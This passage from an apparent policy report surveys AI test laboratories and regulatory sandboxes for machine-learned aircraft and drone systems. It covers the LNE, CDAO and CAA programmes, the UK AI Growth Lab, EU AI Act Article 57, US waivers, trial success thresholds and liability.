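LNE probably comes closest to this description on the civil side. It is a public body attached to the French economy ministry and has evaluated more than 950 AI systems since 2008. LNE describes its AI laboratory, LE.IA, as a third party that tests both software and complete devices. LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2023* describes three platforms: one for simulation, one for real devices in simulated surroundings, and one for physical trials.

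The second platform is a form of hardware in the loop. *LE.IA Immersion*, a page from agrifoodTEF, a European network for testing farm technology, describes a device surrounded by a 300-degree screen. A motion-capture system and a conveyor belt measure how the device moves, and the simulated scene moves to match. The physical platform has a climate chamber and modules for rough ground, mazes, handles and valves, according to agrifoodTEF's *LE.IA Action*. This equipment suits ground robots, but an aircraft system would need flight dynamics, avionics connections and a test aircraft, which LNE would have to get from a partner.

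The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a set of software tools from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). According to *CDAO JATIC*, a page by the software company Kitware, defence programmes had been developing separate test tools that might not work together. In *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022), CDAO promised a compatible set for many kinds of model. Bennet (2022) reported in *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* that the first call to industry concerned object detection and image classification.

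CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) divides testing into four levels: the model, the system containing it, the people using it, and realistic missions. JATIC mainly supports testing of the model. A programme still needs other facilities to test whether the installed network controls the aircraft correctly and whether it misleads the operator.

| Facility | Owner | Function | Access | Public results for learned aircraft systems |
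|---|---|---|---|---|
| LE.IA | LNE, France | Simulation, mixed and physical tests | Clients, with subsidies for some European firms | LNE's share of MLEAP |
| William J. Hughes Technical Center, New Jersey | FAA | Aviation research and testing, especially of air traffic systems | FAA projects and research partners | The Daedalean landing study |
| JATIC | CDAO, United States | Software for testing AI models | Defence programmes; some tools are public | No aircraft evaluation appears to be public |
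| Aeronautical Test Range, Chitradurga | DRDO, India | Flight tests, especially of uncrewed aircraft | Mainly DRDO projects | Flight announcements without AI test data |
| DIANA test centres | Various bodies in NATO countries | A network for trying out new defence technology | Firms chosen for NATO's DIANA accelerator | No AI evaluation of an aircraft appears to be public |

The civil bodies have published much more than the defence facilities, including poor results for the systems they tested. The defence facilities have better access to ranges and aircraft, but outsiders cannot judge how well they test learned components.

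### Accreditation, money and secrecy

A laboratory can show its competence through accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. National bodies such as Cofrac in France and NABL in India check its staff, equipment, impartiality and methods, and accredit it only for particular tests. This works well for measuring temperature or vibration, where the methods are established. MLEAP found no established method of assessing the completeness of training data that a laboratory could be checked against. An accreditor could more easily start with narrower tests, such as measuring a detection rate on protected data. The aviation authority would still have to decide whether the result satisfies its rules.

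A laboratory also needs to protect its impartiality. LNE's services under a European testing programme include help with a product's specification and evaluation plan, and certification of its AI functions. A laboratory that did all three for one product would be checking its own advice, so it should give these jobs to separate teams or refuse to combine them.

Public money pays for much of this work. Companies based in Europe can apply for subsidised tests at LNE. India's government offers up to 75% of the cost of new defence test facilities. In the United States, CDAO's predecessor sought AI testing services under a contract with a ceiling of more than $249 million, according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Applicants in civil certification normally pay for their own tests, which gives a laboratory a reason to please them. An authority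 could limit this by choosing the test cases and receiving every result directly from the laboratory. Public funding makes most sense for the protected test data, because all developers benefit from it and none of them should own it.

Secrecy restricts the data further. Military images may reveal what a sensor can see, and an enemy could learn how to defeat a network from a list of its failures. In civil aviation, MLEAP found no public photographs of aircraft damage because airlines and manufacturers were reluctant to share theirs. One solution is for the developer to give the laboratory a sealed copy of the network. The laboratory runs it on its own secure computers and reports only whether it passed. This also protects the test set from reuse, but a developer who learns only that the network failed will struggle to repair it. The laboratory could supply similar unclassified examples, and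 the authority could send inspectors with security clearance to examine the full results.

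## Regulatory sandboxes and supervised trials in aviation

A laboratory can test a neural network on recorded images and in a simulator, but some of the evidence has to come from flight, before the aircraft is approved. Long before regulators used the term "sandbox", aviation authorities let unapproved aircraft fly under restrictions that protect people who have not agreed to the risk. In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator also helps the firm plan its trial and tries to use what it learns to write better rules.

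### Flying without full approval

| Arrangement | What it allows | How it limits the risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental certificate (US) | Flying an uncertified aircraft for a stated purpose, such as research or showing that it meets the rules | No paying passengers or cargo, an assigned test area until flights show that the aircraft is controllable, and normally no flying over densely populated areas |
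| Permit to fly (UK and EU) | Flying an aircraft that does not meet the ordinary rules, or whose maker has not yet shown that it does | Approved flight conditions, which fix the aircraft's configuration, crew, routes and limits |
| Segregated airspace | Flying a drone beyond its pilot's sight | Other aircraft stay out, or enter only with clearance |
| Atypical air environment (UK) | Flying a drone close to railways, wind turbines and similar structures | Crewed aircraft seldom fly there |
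| Pre-assessed test site (UK) | Testing drones where the authority has already assessed the risks on the ground and in the air | Limits on the size and speed of the aircraft and on the kind of operation |

These arrangements mostly limit how many people a failure could hurt, and none of them certifies a design. Suppose a drone crashes once every 1,000 hours and each crash sweeps an area of 20 square metres. Over a town with 4,000 people per square kilometre, all of them outdoors, it would hit one person every 12,500 hours on average. Over farmland with 20 people per square kilometre, it would hit one every 2.5 million hours, even though it crashes just as often. An authority can therefore allow a trial over farmland while knowing little about the network on board, and a trial that ends without injuries is weak evidence that the network works.

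Many small drones need only an authorisation for the operation, not an airworthiness certificate. British operators apply for this authorisation using the UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment (UK SORA), which combines the danger to people below and to other aircraft into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL). A higher level requires more evidence. sUAS News' *Navigating UK SORA* (2026) describes revised guidance, in force from 1 October 2026, on reducing the harm from a crash and keeping a drone inside its allotted airspace.

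### The British sandbox

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) launched its sandbox in May 2019, initially funded by a government grant. The first projects ranged from air taxis to AI in air traffic control, according to International Airport Review's *UK launches 'Innovation Sandbox' to be at forefront of aviation technology* (2019). ADS Advance's *CAA launches Innovation Sandbox* (2019) reports six participants, including Altitude Angel, which helps integrate drones into airspace.

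*CAA Innovation Hub*, a set of slides from about 2020 by Tait, the CAA's head of innovation, describes how the sandbox worked. The first participants brought their own ideas, in areas including AI and highly autonomous systems. The CAA found this too broad and began setting specific challenges instead. In August 2019 it invited firms that wanted to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight in airspace shared with other aircraft. It received 21 applications, accepted one firm immediately and added three more over six months.

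A participant agreed a technical proposal with the CAA, then went through cycles of planning, testing and learning before a trial. The CAA assigned it a case officer, helped with its test plan, and listed the approvals and evidence it would need. The CAA did not provide money or a place to fly, or guarantee approval. The trial had to fit within the flexibility that aviation rules already allow, so the sandbox did not waive any safety requirements.

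The CAA's *About our research and innovation work* describes today's entry point, a free advisory service of up to seven hours in which staff may tell a firm that its concept is too early for aviation. They probably have to do so often, since Tait reports that most innovators greatly overestimated how ready they were and that even the best-funded companies struggled to deliver.

In the best-documented early trial, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Skyports, Thales and Wingcopter flew medical supplies between hospitals in Oban and on the Isle of Mull, 16 kilometres apart, with help from the CAA's innovation staff. When the Mull hospital ran out of blood collection tubes in June 2020, a drone brought more within 30 minutes, compared with about six hours for the one-way surface journey. The trial made 40 flights in eleven and a half hours of flying, enough to show that the service was useful. Even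 if none of those flights had a serious failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about one flight in 13 by the rule of 3/n.

### What the later trials measured

The CAA later chose two groups of projects for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The CAA's *New trials move the UK closer to allowing everyday drone deliveries* lists six projects, including hospital deliveries in London by Apian and a project at the Snowdonia Aerospace Centre. Its *New trials set to help unlock drone deliveries and inspections* describes the other group, which ranged from consumer deliveries to infrastructure inspection.

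The CAA's *Test & Evaluation Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) gives the fullest account of results. In the year to March 2026, Airspection, the National Police Air Service, Amazon, Matternet and Wing obtained new authorisations to fly. By then, sandbox projects had supplied data from 1,097 flights and more than 200 hours. The CAA does not say how long each project took to go from selection to authorisation. Amazon joined in August 2024, so it must have waited between 8 and 20 months for its new authorisation.

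Each of these authorisations approves an operation under set conditions. The CAA does not report any sandbox project leading to a certified aircraft design or an approved machine-learned component.

The data would not support such an approval either. They cover radar, satellite positioning, radio links and how busy the airspace is. Over a month, the position reported by one operator's drone differed from that of a separate satellite receiver by an average of about 10 metres horizontally and 2 metres vertically. This is useful for deciding how far apart aircraft should fly, although an error in the satellite signals could affect both receivers and go unnoticed. The published list of findings includes nothing about training data, the operational design domain, or how often a network gave a wrong answer.

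Outside the sandbox, the CAA has also collected data on drones flying close to structures. It records incidents, in which a drone leaves its permitted volume, and warning signs, such as a drone straying from its planned route. In more than 450 flights, there were no incidents, but one drone strayed from its route and other aircraft entered the surrounding monitored airspace eight times. By the rule of 3/n, the incident rate could still be as high as about one in 150 flights. The CAA can learn from the warning signs before an accident happens, and it has already used the data to expand its guidance on such flights.

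Routine drone flights remain some way off. In July, the Satellite Applications Catapult complained in *Britain's Drone Economy is Stuck Between Trial and Take-Off* (2026) that almost every commercial drone flight in Britain was still an exception. The Catapult has an interest because it runs a drone test centre, but other reports from the year suggest the same. Ryan (2026), in *UK Plans for BVLOS Drone Airspace Sharing*, described a concept for relying less on restricted areas, which implies that operators still depend on them. On 4 December, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AirborneRF drone could cut London hospital courier from "hours to minutes"* that faster hospital deliveries in London still needed regulators to accept a new airspace data platform.

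Companies can also get permission outside a sandbox. *Manna Secures SAIL III Operational Authorisation from UK Civil Aviation Authority* (sUAS News, 2026) reports that Manna, a delivery company, obtained a SAIL III authorisation in June 2026 and described itself as one of the first delivery firms to do so. Comparing the two routes would require application dates and refusals for both, which the CAA's annual report does not give.

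AI may get more attention next year. Sir Stephen Hillier, the CAA's chair, made AI a priority for 2026–27 in a letter to ministers, *Enabling Safe AI-Driven Innovation in UK Aviation* (2026), and promised initial guidance early in 2027. He described sandboxes as a way to expose gaps in the rules and unfamiliar risks. A useful first step would be to ask participants which functions use machine learning and to collect data on those functions separately.

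### The AI Growth Lab

The British government wants a stronger sandbox that can suspend legal requirements. *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), proposed temporary exemptions for AI products that existing rules hold back. Each firm would receive a licence with its own safeguards, and supervisors could end a trial at any time. Ministers could then make successful changes permanent through secondary legislation, which Parliament examines less closely than an Act.

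The department argues that some rules needlessly assume that a person does the work. It also intends to allow no exemptions from certain "red lines", including safety provisions. These aims could conflict in aviation. A rule that requires a pilot to look out for other aircraft assumes a human but is also a safety provision. Before the Lab could help aviation, someone would have to decide whether to protect the rule's wording or its purpose and, if its purpose, how to show that a camera and a network achieve it.

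The department's evidence for faster results comes mainly from finance. The department credits the Financial Conduct Authority's innovation programme, which includes a sandbox, with bringing products to market 40% sooner. But regulators choose which firms enter a sandbox, and if they choose promising ones, those firms might have moved faster anyway. A financial regulator can also limit a trial to a few customers and small sums, whereas in aviation a crash could kill someone even if the regulator allows only a few flights.

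So far the AI Growth Lab exists only in an advisory version, which the government launched for legal services in June 2026. *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* states that taking part does not amount to approval and leaves the law unchanged. Ministers planned to extend the lab to other sectors later that year, according to *Legal innovation to be supercharged by new AI growth project* (2026).

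The power to suspend rules requires an Act of Parliament. The King's Speech in May announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which Pinsent Masons expected within months (*King’s Speech*). *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), government guidance from July, lists medicines, autonomous shipping and cross-economy AI as possible uses, but not aviation. In September, HM Treasury promised in *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) that the powers would be ready to use in 2027.

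Lawyers disagree about the proposal. In IAPP's *The potential and perils of the UK's AI Growth Labs proposal*, Duhs, a privacy lawyer who once negotiated data protection law for the government, warns that declining to enforce enacted law could run into constitutional problems. Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill* welcomes the prospect of giving ministers very wide power to amend legislation, arguing that Parliament cannot keep up with technology. Ministers will find it easier to justify suspending a rule if the trial measures what the rule was meant to protect.

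### Article 57 and aircraft

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, which it may set up jointly with other states. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but amendments moved it to August 2027. *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (THEMIS 5.0, 2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendments entered into force. Denmark had already opened a scheme for AI and data protection in 2024, and Spain had chosen twelve high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025.

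In a regulatory sandbox, a provider and the authority agree a plan for developing and testing a system for a limited time before it goes on the market. The plan may include supervised tests in real conditions. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and results. The provider can use this report as evidence of compliance, and the bodies that later assess the product must take it into account favourably. This could save time, but the product still has to go through its ordinary assessment.

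The EU AI Act's regulatory sandbox scheme does not yet cover aircraft, because Article 2(2) says that Article 57, which sets up the sandboxes, applies only once the Act's high-risk requirements are part of aviation law. A company with a neural network that detects runways can still apply for a permit to fly and discuss special conditions with EASA.

Article 2 also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sold the same navigation network to an air force and to a maker of civil drones, the exclusion would cover only the military use. The CAA is working with Britain's Military Aviation Authority on guidance for dual-use drones. A shared approach could avoid duplicate tests, provided civil regulators do not treat a risk accepted for a military mission as acceptable over a town.

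### American waivers and isolated computers

In the United States, "sandbox" can also mean a computing environment that keeps experimental software away from working systems. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 uses the word in this sense. Section 1534 required the Pentagon to set up a task force by 1 April 2026 to coordinate sandboxes where staff can experiment with AI, develop it and learn to use it. The Pentagon does not appear to have published results from the task force. Engineers could use such a sandbox to find faults in an aircraft's network, but they would still need separate permission to fly the aircraft.

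Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let companies ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal regulations that obstruct an AI product. Each waiver or modification would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total. The bill does not appear to have passed, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

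The FAA already grants exceptions without such a law. Its *Drone Normalization* (2026) strategy describes pilot programmes, case-by-case waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight, and a plan to issue waivers under section 927 of its 2024 reauthorisation act. The agency says small early operations supplied the data for later rules. It issued its first drone exemptions of this period in 2014, but a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight was still among its goals for 2026.

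| Scheme | What a participant gets | Can it suspend rules? | Open to civil aviation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA sandbox | Advice and a supervised trial | No | Yes |
| Advisory AI Growth Lab | Joint guidance from regulators | No | Legal services came first |
| Planned UK sandbox powers | A trial with temporary exemptions | Yes | Not among the uses named in July 2026 |
| EU Article 57 | A supervised trial and an exit report | No, but it gives protection from some fines | Not yet |
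| FAA waivers | Permission to depart from particular rules | Yes | Yes, for drones |
| Pentagon AI sandboxes | An isolated computing environment | No | No |

### How a trial should end

Sandbox rules tend to be clearer about when to stop a dangerous trial than about what counts as success. The British guidance of July 2026 allows a pause or a stop if risks emerge, and promises permanent changes where testing shows an approach is safe and effective, but it sets no general threshold for success. A regulator should agree on a threshold with each firm before the first flight, because both will find it harder to be strict after a year of work.

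The threshold also determines how large the trial must be. Suppose a trial must show with 95% confidence that a drone's network detects at least 99% of nearby aircraft. That takes 299 independent encounters without a miss, as it would in a laboratory. In the CAA's data on flights near structures, about 450 flights included eight encounters close enough to count. At that rate, 299 encounters would take nearly 17,000 flights, about 15 times as many as the sandbox projects had made by March 2026. In segregated airspace, the trial would take even longer, because the aircraft that the network has to detect are kept away. The firm would have to stage encounters with cooperating pilots or use a simulator validated by test flights.

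Liability is easier to settle. Under Article 57, providers remain liable for harm to third parties, but they face no administrative fines if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The British proposal would also preserve people's rights to compensation. British law already makes an aircraft's owner liable for damage on the ground without proof of negligence. This matters for machine learning because a victim could struggle to prove why a network failed. A regulator should also check that a small firm has enough insurance to pay.

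Incident reports need to cover not only accidents but also wrong outputs from a learned component that a monitor or a pilot corrected, the equivalent of a drone straying from its route. Regulators should require firms to report these outputs with the network version and the hours flown on it. No such figures are public for the X-62A dogfights.

Under Article 57, an exit report becomes public only if both the provider and the authority agree. A firm whose trial went badly will rarely agree, so the published reports would probably make the technology look better than it is. Firms have good reasons to keep some results private, but a regulator can publish failure counts without revealing a design.

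### Faster learning, or approval by another route

Critics worry that a trial can turn into an approval that nobody formally gave. If a regulator extends it several times and customers rely on the service, stopping it becomes difficult. Staff who helped plan the tests may also be reluctant to find fault with the results. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA faced a stronger version of this conflict. The CAA partly separates the roles, since the team that collects trial data does not oversee the operations. A regulator could go further and give the final decision to people who had no part in the trial.

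Aviation's record so far suggests that sandboxes and exemptions are slow to lead to routine use. Britain's sandbox opened in 2019 and the FAA's exemptions go back further, yet routine flights beyond the pilot's sight have taken years to arrive, and no sandbox appears to have produced an approved machine-learned flight function. The planned British powers would make the move to routine use easier, because ministers could turn a temporary exemption into permanent law.

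Sandboxes have helped regulators learn about drones and airspace. Neither the CAA nor the FAA appears to have published a comparison of similar projects inside and outside such schemes, so it is unknown whether sandboxes shorten the path to a safe approval. Such a comparison would need to include applicants that regulators turned away, trials that firms abandoned, and the safety record of products that later entered service.
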